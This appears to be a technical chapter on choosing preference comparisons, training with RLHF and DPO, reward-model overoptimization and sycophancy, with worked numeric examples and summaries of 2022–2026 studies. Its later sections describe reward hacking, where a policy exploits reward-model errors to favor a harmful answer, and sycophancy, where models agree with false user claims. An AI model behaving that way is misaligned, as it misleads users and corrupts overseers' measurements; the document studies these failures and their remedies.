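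The information from a comparison also depends on how much the answers' features differ, so evenly matched pairs are not always best. Suppose there is a single feature with a weight of 1. If two answers differ by x on that feature, raters prefer the better one with probability p = σ(x), and the comparison gives x²p(1 − p) of information about the weight. This is close to zero for near-identical answers, 0.20 at a difference of 1, and 0.17 at 5. It peaks at 0.44 when the difference is about 2.4 and raters prefer the better answer 92% of the time. Stanford's slides on elicitation recommend pairs where this probability is near 50%. That advice is right for a test whose questions have known difficulties, where only the person's ability is unknown, but it can mislead when the unknowns are feature weights. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which applies Fisher information to reward models, recommends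 pairs that differ moderately in reward and cover a wide range of features.

### Rules for choosing the next pair

With several features, the modeler adds up the tables from all comparisons, together with the information in the prior, to get an information matrix. D-optimal design picks the pair that most increases the determinant of this matrix, which shrinks the volume of the region where the weights plausibly lie. The gain from a new pair has a simple formula:

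gain = ln(1 + p(1 − p)v), where v = xᵀΣx

Here Σ is the inverse of the information matrix, and v is the model's current variance for the difference between the two answers' scores.

This rule helps with the reward model that could not separate accuracy from length. Suppose each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, and raters have made 40 comparisons in which the accurate answer was also 100 words longer. For another such pair, v is 0.12 and the gain is 0.02. For a pair in which the accurate answer is 100 words shorter, v is 2, the model predicts an even split, and the gain is 0.41. D-optimal design therefore selects the second kind of pair, which helps determine whether raters were favoring accuracy or length.

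Two related rules use the same matrix. A-optimal design minimizes the average variance of the weights, and E-optimal design improves the estimate of the least certain combination of them. Measuring length in words instead of hundreds of words can change which comparisons a researcher would choose under these two rules, but not under D-optimal design, provided the prior is rescaled to match. Researchers can also apply optimal design to longer questions. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) applies it to lists of answers.

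A simpler rule picks the pair with the largest posterior variance v and ignores p. It can waste money on obvious comparisons. When one answer is excellent and the other is nonsense, v may be large because their scores could differ by 6 or by 10, but a rater will choose the excellent one in either case.

Expected information gain avoids this waste by separating the model's uncertainty from the rater's. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions under each plausible set of weights. Entropy, H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), is 0 for a certain outcome and 0.69 for an even chance. Suppose that every plausible set of weights predicts an even split for one pair. For a second pair, half the sets predict that 95% of raters will choose A and half predict 5%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs. The gain is 0 for the first, because the answer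 would not favour any set of weights over another, and 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49 for the second.

In some problems, a few well-chosen questions are enough to learn a preference. A hospital choosing a diagnostic test has to weigh missed diseases against false alarms. If doctors compare two tests with slightly different balances, their answer shows which side their preferred balance lies on, and the next question can halve the remaining range. Ten halvings narrow it about a thousandfold. This works because there is only one unknown and the doctors answer reliably. In robotics, Stanford's slides describe a method that picks the comparison that rules out the most possible goals whichever way the person answers. A simulated car drove erratically before any questions, kept to its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70.

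#### Starting without data

All of these rules need a model that makes sensible predictions, and a new project doesn't have one. *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli, 2025) cites benchmarks in which random selection beats well-known active rules when there are no initial labels and the budget is small. Active rules tend to pick outliers, and a model trained on outliers makes poor choices for the next round.

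One solution is to find the direction in which the items vary most and use it as a provisional ranking before collecting any comparisons. On data about credit, careers and social status, this worked better than starting active learning from scratch. However, the labels came from a simulated expert, and the method only helps if the main direction of variation is related to what people value. Chatbot answers might vary most in length, so a few hundred random comparisons are a safer start.

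### Choosing the rater as well

Raters differ in reliability, which the parameter λ measures, so a project can choose who answers each question. A comparison provides λ²p(1 − p) units of information about the difference in utility between two answers, where p also depends on λ. Suppose an expert has λ = 2, an ordinary rater has λ = 1, and the expert costs three times as much.

| Difference in utility | Information from ordinary rater | Information from expert |
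|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1.10 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

The expert is worth the money only for the evenly matched pair. When the difference is 3, the expert gives less information than the ordinary rater, even at the same price. This is because the expert almost always picks the better answer, while the ordinary rater's occasional errors help show how large the difference is.

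This calculation assumes that each λ is already known, but estimating them takes many comparisons. Liu and colleagues point out that most methods also assume a rater is equally reliable on every subject. They describe a 2024 method that lets reliability vary by type of conversation and uses D-optimal design to choose the conversation and the rater together. For example, it might assign medical questions to a nurse and coding questions to a programmer.

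Selecting raters for reliability can also narrow the range of opinion in the data. A careful rater with unusual tastes gets a low reliability estimate and therefore fewer questions, which leaves less and less chance to correct the mistake. Sending most of the work to a few people also limits how much information their answers can add, since choices by the same rater are correlated. A project can reduce both risks by guaranteeing every rater a minimum number of randomly chosen comparisons.

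### Acting while learning

A company that asks users which of two answers they prefer is also serving those users. Pairing a good answer with a bad one may be informative, but it wastes the user's time on the bad one. The company therefore has to balance exploration (trying uncertain options to learn about them) against exploitation (using the option that currently looks best).

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for clinical trials in 1933, strikes this balance by acting on random draws from the posterior. In practice, the system approximates the posterior with a bell curve around the best-fitting weights, draws a set of weights from it, shows the option that scores highest under those weights, and updates the posterior with the user's response.

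Stanford's textbook gives an example with a single weight for a user's taste, estimated at 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each round, the system draws a weight from this posterior and tries the item that scores highest under it. The three items have feature values of 0.5, 1.0 and −0.3, so the second scores highest whenever the draw is positive, and the third whenever it is negative. The system therefore tries the third item in about 0.8% of rounds, but would try it in 27% if the standard deviation were 2. The method's theoretical guarantees assume that tastes stay fixed. If users change their minds after the posterior has narrowed, the system may take a long time to detect the change.

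#### Dueling bandits

In a dueling bandit problem, the system repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one won. (A "bandit" is a slot machine, and the original problem was choosing which of several machines to play.) If the options also depend on a context, such as a prompt, the problem is a contextual dueling bandit. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) describes the original form of RLHF this way.

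Algorithms that choose comparisons usually try to find the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option more than half the time in direct comparisons. Researchers judge an algorithm by its regret, the total amount by which the options it shows fall short of the best one. Strong regret counts the shortfall of both options in each comparison. Weak regret counts only the shortfall of the better one, which suits a service whose users can ignore the worse answer.

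When preferences form a cycle, there may be no Condorcet winner, and the designer needs a different target, such as the Borda winner, which is the option with the highest average win rate. Even when a Condorcet winner exists, minimizing regret is a different goal from collecting informative data. An algorithm that minimizes strong regret ends up comparing the winner with itself, which gives users good answers but produces no new information.

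#### Assistance games

Bandit algorithms treat the person as a source of labels, but in an assistance game the person also acts. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors introduced these games in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. As Stanford's glossary describes them, a robot and a person both try to maximize the person's reward, but the robot does not initially know what that reward is. The robot has a reason to ask questions, because understanding the person's goal better helps it serve that goal.

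Suppose an assistant has to book a flight and thinks there is a 60% chance that the traveller wants the cheapest one and a 40% chance that they want the fastest. The right booking is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 1 for the traveller's time and annoyance. Booking the cheapest flight at once is worth 6 on average, while asking first is worth 9 if the traveller answers reliably. If the assistant were already 95% sure, booking at once would be worth 9.5, so it should not ask. If the traveller's answer would be right only 65% of the time, asking would be worth 5.5, less than the 6 from booking at once.

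The person in an assistance game may also choose actions to teach the system what they want. A traveller might reject a good flight to show how much they dislike early departures. Unless the system treats the rejection as a lesson, it will infer that the flight was bad in every respect. An assistance game therefore needs a model of how people teach as well as of what they want, and mistakes in either can make the system learn the wrong goal.

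### Experiments with language models

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) reported that active selection could reach high performance with far fewer questions than passive collection. Its best method, double Thompson sampling, samples twice from the posterior and compares the best answer under each sample. Three experiments from 2026 had more mixed results.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest comparison of rules for choosing which two answers to compare. For every prompt, 30 open models from 12 families each wrote an answer, and the researchers tried nine rules for choosing a pair. For most of the rules, a language model scored the answers to decide which was better. The researchers used each resulting dataset to train an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting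 model for seven of the nine rules. The second column averages four benchmarks, and the third gives accuracy on RewardBench 2. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 in the second column and 0.02 in the third as noise.

| How the pair was chosen | After DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
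| MaxMinLCB, another dueling-bandit rule | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Best answer under one random draw, worst under another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large Qwen model against a small one, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB did worse than random selection in both columns. They found good answers but compared them with each other, which left DPO little difference to learn from. The two rules that look for a wide gap did much better. With them, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results after DPO than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models gained less, needing about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection. Active selection reduced only the number of labels needed, since the project still had to generate 30 answers for every prompt.

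The best rule for choosing pairs depends on what the data are for. Choosing the most uncertain pair was about as good as random selection for reward models but clearly worse for DPO. Always pairing the same two Qwen models gave the highest average score after DPO but by far the worst reward model, probably because a reward model needs training on more varied answers.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection. They trained four models of up to seven billion parameters with online DPO, in which the model being trained writes the answers. Their active rule picked the prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs with the widest gap in estimated reward. It won no more often than random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Active selection did help the fragile Gemma-2B model. With one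 judge of harmlessness, random selection lowered that model's benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 because some runs collapsed, while active selection left it almost unchanged.

Both projects looked for wide gaps, but only one found large savings, probably because their pools of candidates differed. Thirty models of different sizes produce both excellent and terrible answers, so a rule has a lot to choose from, while answers from one model tend to be similar in quality. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, and they note that much larger models might behave differently.

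The largest claimed saving comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on choices simulated by a larger reward model. For each prompt, the Gemma model wrote 16 answers. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicted the winner of every pair, and the system selected the pair on which their predictions varied most for comparison. For a prompt about a sentence's sentiment, it would select "positive" and "Neutral" rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

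With fewer than 20,000 choices, this system matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. Selection explains only part of this tenfold reduction. The ordinary version collected all its comparisons from the starting model, while the new one updated both the policy and the reward model after every 64 choices. A version that updated in the same way but used random pairs also did much better than ordinary RLHF, though not as well as the full system. The paper also projects a thousandfold reduction, with a million choices matching ordinary RLHF trained on a billion. The experiments stopped at about 200,000 choices, so this projection extends the new system's curve fivefold and the ordinary one's 5,000-fold.

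None of these three experiments collected new choices from people. In the DeepMind study, the simulated rater followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, as the reward model assumed, and the same simulator graded the results. The savings therefore show what selection can do when the choice model is right and the rater never gets tired or confused.

### Linear formulas and deep networks

The formula for information assumes fixed features, but a language model's features change during training. One can work around this by treating only the last layer as unknown, or by treating the whole network as linear near its current parameters and using each answer's gradient as its features. Both approximations are reasonable for small updates, but after a large one, pairs that seemed informative may no longer be informative. Liu and colleagues say that the quality of such approximations has not been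 fully studied.

According to Stanford's slides, the error of an active version of DPO is at most proportional to d/√n, where n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of independent directions in the last layer's features. If all 4,096 features of a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model are independent, d/√n is still 41 after 10,000 comparisons and falls to 1 only after about 17 million. The real error may be far below this limit, especially if many features are redundant, but a developer can't use the theorem to decide how many comparisons to buy for a model of this size.

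Ensembles measure uncertainty without the linear formula, but they can underestimate it. The 100 networks in the DeepMind study all used the same underlying features. If those features omit something that matters to people, all 100 networks can agree on a wrong prediction, and the system will not request a comparison.

### Estimates from adaptively chosen data

Choosing comparisons based on earlier results can bias simple estimates. Suppose a chatbot has a true win rate of 50%. The system compares it once, then compares it a second time only if it won. The recorded win rate is 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and 100% a quarter of the time, so it averages 37.5%. This average is too low because a first loss ends the comparisons, while a first win can still be offset by a loss. The usual confidence interval can also be wrong, because it assumes that the number of comparisons did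 not depend on the results.

Choosing questions based on earlier answers does not invalidate a Bayesian posterior if the choice model and the prior are right, because the likelihood includes all the answers used to choose them. If the choice model is wrong, the fitted scores depend on how often each pair appears, which active selection changes. Two teams could then question the same people and get different rankings because they used different selection rules.

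One remedy is to record the probability with which the system chose each pair and give more weight to unlikely choices, so that a pair with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times. This requires some randomness, since no weight can make up for pairs that a rule would never choose. Very small probabilities can also let a few responses dominate the estimate. In the Thompson sampling example, a response to the third item would count about 120 times. A simpler precaution is to set aside part of the budget for randomly chosen comparisons and use only those for evaluation.

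### Informative pairs can be hard to judge

A pair can be close because both answers are good in different ways, or because both contain subtle errors. Raters need longer to judge such pairs and are more likely to guess. The formula for information assumes that a rater's λ is the same for every pair. If λ drops from 1 to 0.5 when two answers are equally good, the information from comparing them falls from 0.25 to 0.06. A comparison that 75% of raters would decide the same way provides 0.19 if λ is still 1. If the close pair also takes twice as long to judge, it provides about a sixth as much information per minute as the easier one.

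Raters who can't tell which answer is better may choose the longer or more confident one, which biases the data, whereas random guessing would only add noise. A system that selects mostly close pairs then gets much of its data from comparisons decided by style, and the reward model learns to give style more weight than it would from random pairs. Choosing pairs by expected information gain does not prevent this, because a consistent preference for length counts as a clear answer.

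In a pilot study, researchers could measure the problem by giving raters a mixture of random and actively chosen pairs, repeating some of them later with the answers in the opposite order, and recording how long each judgement takes. They could then estimate λ separately for close and lopsided pairs and choose the pairs expected to give the most information per hour of paid work. To find out whether active selection saves money, they would need to train one system on each kind of data, with equal spending on raters, and ask a separate group of people which system they prefer.

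## Training a system on learned preferences

Once developers have collected comparisons, they can use them to change what a system does. Lambert places this step between training on example answers and training on tasks that a program can check in the usual sequence for language models.

### The objective and its solution

For a prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β D(π, π_ref)

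Here r is the learned reward, averaged over the answers y that π generates, D is the KL divergence, π_ref is the reference policy (usually the model as it stood before this step), and β is the weight of the divergence penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, which limits how far it can change to increase the reward.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

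π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z. Substituting that into the objective turns it into

β ln Z(x) − β D(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so any other policy does worse.

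Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true utilities of 0, 1 and −1. The third answer is impressive but contains a harmful error that the reward model does not detect, so the learned rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| Policy | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Expected reward | True utility | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
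| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | −0.24 | 0.32 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.97 | −0.95 | 1.47 |

The expected reward nearly triples while the true utility falls almost to its minimum. A developer who watched only the reward would consider the training a success.

Comparisons can't determine the zero point of the reward for each prompt, but the formula shows that the best policy doesn't depend on it. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels in Z. The unit of reward does matter, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. That unit depends on how noisy the raters were, so a β of 0.1 may allow much more movement in one project than in another.

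A very small β also removes variety. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, the reward model reflects this exactly, and the reference policy writes each half the time. The trained policy then writes A 60% of the time with β = 1, 84% with β = 0.25, and about 98% with β = 0.1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* calls the extreme case preference collapse.

A language model has too many possible answers to calculate Z, so developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), subtracts β times the logarithm of π/π_ref from the reward model's score for each answer. It then makes answers that did better than expected more probable, while limiting how much each update can change the model. According to Liu and colleagues, PPO takes a lot of computation because it requires new answers at every stage and a second model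 to estimate the expected score.

### From the objective to DPO

DPO, which needs no separate reward model, uses the solution in reverse. If every reward function has a best policy, then every policy is the best one for some reward function. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the term with Z cancels, and the difference in reward is

r(A) − r(B) = β [ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))]

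The Bradley-Terry model depends only on this difference, so training adjusts the policy directly until the logistic function of the right-hand side predicts the raters' choices. When a rater prefers A, the loss is −ln σ of the right-hand side, the same loss used to fit a reward model.

The two routes agree on the three answers. At β = 1, the third answer's log-ratio is ln(0.529/0.2) = 0.97 and the second's is ln(0.292/0.3) = −0.03. The difference is 1.00, which equals the difference between their learned rewards. Removing the reward model helps only when the reward model caused the error. If raters themselves prefer the third answer to the second 73% of the time, DPO with plenty of data ends at the same harmful policy as RLHF.

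Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the policy ranks the two in the wrong order. The weight on a pair is 0.88 when the ranking is wrong by 2 units of reward and falls to 0.12 when it is right by the same amount. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without these weights could make the model degenerate. In their experiments on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO did, and it matched or beat existing methods in summarization and single-turn dialogue.

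The loss has two weaknesses. First, it depends only on relative probabilities. Suppose raters compare only the second and third answers and prefer the second. Training could lower the second from 0.3 to 0.2 and the third from 0.2 to 0.05. The difference in log-ratios rises from 0 to 0.98, so the loss falls, even though the preferred answer became less likely. The freed probability goes to the first answer, which the raters did not compare. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* calls this likelihood displacement and attributes it to the limits of a fixed dataset.

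Most pairs in a preference dataset are compared only once, so the recorded winner has won every time. DPO's loss therefore keeps falling as the difference between the two responses' scores grows without limit, just as the maximum likelihood score of an item that wins all 4 of its comparisons is infinite. The KL penalty affects DPO's target solution but does not limit how far the policy moves during training. A variant called identity preference optimization (IPO) penalizes the squared distance between the score difference and a target value, so its loss is lowest at a finite difference.

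The meaning of β varies between sources, which matters to anyone implementing these formulas. Liu and colleagues call the penalty weight τ and define β as 1/τ. Their formula for the difference in reward correctly divides by β, but their DPO probability and loss multiply by it. With a penalty weight of 0.25, their loss would multiply the log-ratios by 4 instead of 0.25. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), β stands for optimization pressure, so a larger β allows more movement.

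### When a separate reward model helps

RLHF and DPO have the same ideal solution, but real models may be unable to represent it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens with unlimited data.

| What the models can represent | Result |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | RLHF and DPO tie |
| The true reward, but not the best policy | RLHF is at least as good |
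| The best policy, but not the true reward | DPO is at least as good |
| Neither | Either can be better |

In the second case, RLHF learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy that the policy model can represent. DPO instead finds the policy whose log-ratios best predict the comparisons, which may not have the highest reward. In the third case, RLHF loses information when it compresses the comparisons into an inadequate reward model. If neither model is adequate but both can represent the same reward functions, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

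A policy usually has a harder task than a reward model. The reward model only scores finished answers, while the policy has to choose the first word of an answer with the right probability, which requires estimating how good the possible continuations will be. This helps explain how InstructGPT could train a 175-billion-parameter policy with a six-billion-parameter reward model.

The difference in difficulty also affects how much data each method needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-word answers in which only k of d features affect the reward for the first word. After n comparisons, a reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k ln(d)/n, while DPO's error shrinks only in proportion to d/n. They cite a study in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. At those shares, with 4,096 features and ignoring constants, DPO would need only about 1.6 to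 2.9 times as much data as the reward model.

This theorem is also weaker than it first appears. The fast rate is for an estimator that directly limits the number of features, which is impractical when there are thousands. The practical alternative has an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The lower bound on DPO's error holds only when n exceeds roughly d², and at that size the practical estimator's guarantee is weaker than DPO's.

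Shi and colleagues ran experiments using a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters and another model as the source of true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers, RLHF did better than online DPO, though RLHF had the advantage of receiving the true reward instead of having to learn it. When they trained only the last part of the reward model, online DPO did better. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implied rewards, especially when data were scarce. Shi and colleagues point to larger studies with the same pattern, including a study of the Tulu 2 models in which RLHF beat DPO when the reward model was good.

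According to a theorem in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, DPO on a fixed dataset needs comparisons that cover every answer any policy might produce, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the answers the best policy produces. The online method can try an answer that is missing from the data and score it with the reward model, which helps only if the reward model scores such answers accurately. A separate reward model therefore makes most sense when comparisons are scarce and the developer can test its scores on new answers. DPO suits a project with little computing power and a dataset of answers similar to those the final system should write.

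### How training finds the errors

In the three-answer example, training reduced the true utility from the start. As 1/β rises from zero, the true utility initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance, under the reference policy, between the learned reward and the true utility. Here that covariance is −0.17. It is negative because the worst answer has the highest learned reward and is fairly common.

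A reward model usually matches people's judgments of ordinary answers and fails on unusual ones. We can represent this by changing the reference probabilities to 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, which makes the covariance positive.

| Policy | Probability of third answer | Expected reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| β = 1 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.11 | 0.38 |
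| β = 0.25 | 0.74 | 1.73 | −0.48 |

The true utility rises and then falls while the reward keeps rising. This is called overoptimization, or reward hacking when the policy gains reward by exploiting errors. Training makes the third answer the most common one, but that answer appears in only about 4% of random pairs from the reference policy, so the mistake would barely affect the results of a test on held-out comparisons.

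Two mechanisms combine here. One is selection, which favors answers whose scores are too high, even when the errors are random. Suppose a learned score equals an answer's quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. On average, the best-scoring of 1,000 answers will score about 4.6 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but only about 2.3 of that will be quality, and the rest will be error. The reward model therefore overestimates the quality of the chosen answer, though that quality still improves as the number of answers grows.

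The other mechanism is distribution shift, which can lower quality. For example, if the reward model has learned to reward length, optimization produces answers longer than any that raters saw. Adding more text no longer helps at that point, and the learned score no longer corresponds to quality.

#### The curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) systematically measured how a policy's true performance rises and then falls as it is optimized against a learned reward model. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, 10% of which were reserved for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the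 gold model.

The experiments used either PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Best-of-n has a known KL divergence from the original policy of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and coefficients a and b that depend on the reward model, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

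Best-of-n: d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance of its peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. That is a stronger test than fitting the data used to choose the formula.

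Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so performance declined more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimize more than one with 1.2 billion, though the comparison included only these two sizes. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL budget suited to one method is wrong for the other.

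The gold model is the design's main convenience but also a weakness, because it is itself a reward model and may share errors with the reward models it was used to train. Gao and colleagues also note that the experiment leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the gap between what raters choose and what people want.

#### Later results

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that do not train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) took the curve found for reinforcement learning and fitted it to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality. The curve fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Correcting the objective for length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

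The 2022 study did not find a clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. When K is smaller than ln M, the policy leaves some of the data's information unused. When K is larger, the extra freedom brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. A developer who doubles the number of comparisons can therefore allow only about 0.7 nats more divergence.

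They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the number of answers, up to 8,192 per prompt, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

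If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%, and doubling 300,000 would add less than 3%. These figures assume more data of the same kind, with pairs chosen in advance, so they do not apply to the adaptive selection that saved so many comparisons in other experiments.

The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence that gains slow down. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted about as well as √ln M, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The fits of 97% to 99% reported in the abstract are for noise-free labels, and those for noisy labels were 95% to 96%. Like the experiments by Gao and colleagues, these used no human judgements. They only selected or reweighted a fixed model's answers, without training a policy by reinforcement learning.

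### Testing the remedies

An ensemble of reward models can expose errors where the models' scores differ. Suppose three models score the third answer 4, 2 and 0 and give matching scores to the other two. Averaging leaves the third answer's reward at 2. If the developer instead uses the lowest score for each answer, the rewards become 0, 1 and 0. With the original reference probabilities and β = 0.25, the policy then produces the second answer 96% of the time, and the true utility rises from −0.95 to 0.95.

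If all three models score the third answer 2, the ensemble gives no protection. The 100 networks in the DeepMind study could likewise all agree on a wrong prediction. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and others whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Using the lowest score is one form of pessimism, which lowers the reward of answers that the data barely cover. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that a policy trained on ordinary maximum likelihood rewards can fail where one trained on pessimistic rewards succeeds, provided the data cover good answers. But pessimism also suppresses unusual answers that are good. If the third answer had been worth 2, the pessimistic policy would have had a utility of 0.98 and the ordinary one 1.97.

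A less drastic correction, which follows from the theory of Aouad and colleagues, is to score each answer by its expected quality given all the comparisons. An answer unlike anything in the data then gets an average score rather than a high one. A policy's expected quality equals its expected score, and more optimization does no harm on average. However, this requires a correct prior and a correct choice model, and training a neural network in the usual way guarantees neither.

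Developers can address distribution shift directly by collecting fresh data. After each round of training, raters compare answers from the new policy, and the developer updates the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same distance d into k rounds would add b d ln k to the gain. Their formula also implies that the best attainable gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so ten rounds would multiply it by ten. That can't continue indefinitely, and they say the result must break down above some number of rounds. The DeepMind experiment that updated its reward model after every 64 choices supports the general idea, since much of its saving remained even with random pairs. In the three-answer example, raters would constantly see the third answer in new comparisons. Their choices would correct the reward model if they noticed the answer's error, but would reinforce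 the model's mistake if they didn't.

Early stopping ends training before the decline. In the 2022 experiments, the KL penalty worked in the same way. It made the gold score level off sooner, but at any given divergence the score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

A developer can't locate the peak just by using stopping or a penalty. With a rare third answer in the example, the best β is about 0.9, while in the original version it is best not to train at all, but the learned reward rises smoothly in both. To find the peak, people must judge samples from the policy during training, and they must be able to notice errors that the original raters missed. Estimating a win rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points takes about 384 independent comparisons at each checkpoint.

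### Answers that exploit the rater

All of these remedies treat the raters' judgements as correct. But a policy can also gain reward by producing answers that raters wrongly approve of, such as answers that agree with them. A model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice is called sycophancy.

The best-known study, by Sharma and others, found sycophancy in five AI assistants across a range of writing tasks, according to the summary in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026). In Anthropic's preference data, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. *Semantic Reward Collapse* suggests that a single score mixes dissatisfaction with wrong answers and dissatisfaction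 with socially uncomfortable ones. This mechanism is plausible but has not been measured.

Optimization can amplify a slight preference for agreement. Suppose a user states something false, the reference policy agrees 30% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. The difference in reward is only 0.2. With β = 1, the trained policy agrees 34% of the time, but with β = 0.1 it agrees 76% of the time. More generally, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that for small amounts of training, sycophancy increases when agreement and learned reward have a positive covariance under the starting policy.

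Asking more raters may not remove bias from preference data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people who work under the same conditions can acquire the same bias, so checks on agreement between raters will not detect it. For example, if all the raters are tired and find disagreement unpleasant, their answers will be wrong in the same way.

#### Measurements from 2026

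Recent work finds a smaller role for preference data than this account suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded answers in three datasets (Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment), accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. It also cites a study by Cheng and others that found more social sycophancy in preferred answers across four datasets, again by small margins. These results do not settle how much sycophancy training adds, because a small margin in the data can still produce a large change in the policy, as the 55% example shows.

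*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) addresses that question by testing open models after each stage of training. The tests measure how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, whether it echoes the user's opinions, and whether it validates people too readily. Sycophancy rose from the base model to the final model in every family tested, but supervised fine-tuning on example answers generally caused the largest increase. DPO raised the rate at which Tülu 3 gave up correct answers by 7.2 percentage points, mainly on philosophical topics, while a related method left SmolLM3's rate unchanged.

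These results are good evidence that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy in those models. Both models learned from fixed datasets, so the results apply less directly to a commercial assistant that learns from its users' approval. The example answers used in fine-tuning may also come from other chatbots that were trained on preferences. If so, human approval could still be the original cause of the sycophancy, passed on through those chatbots' answers.

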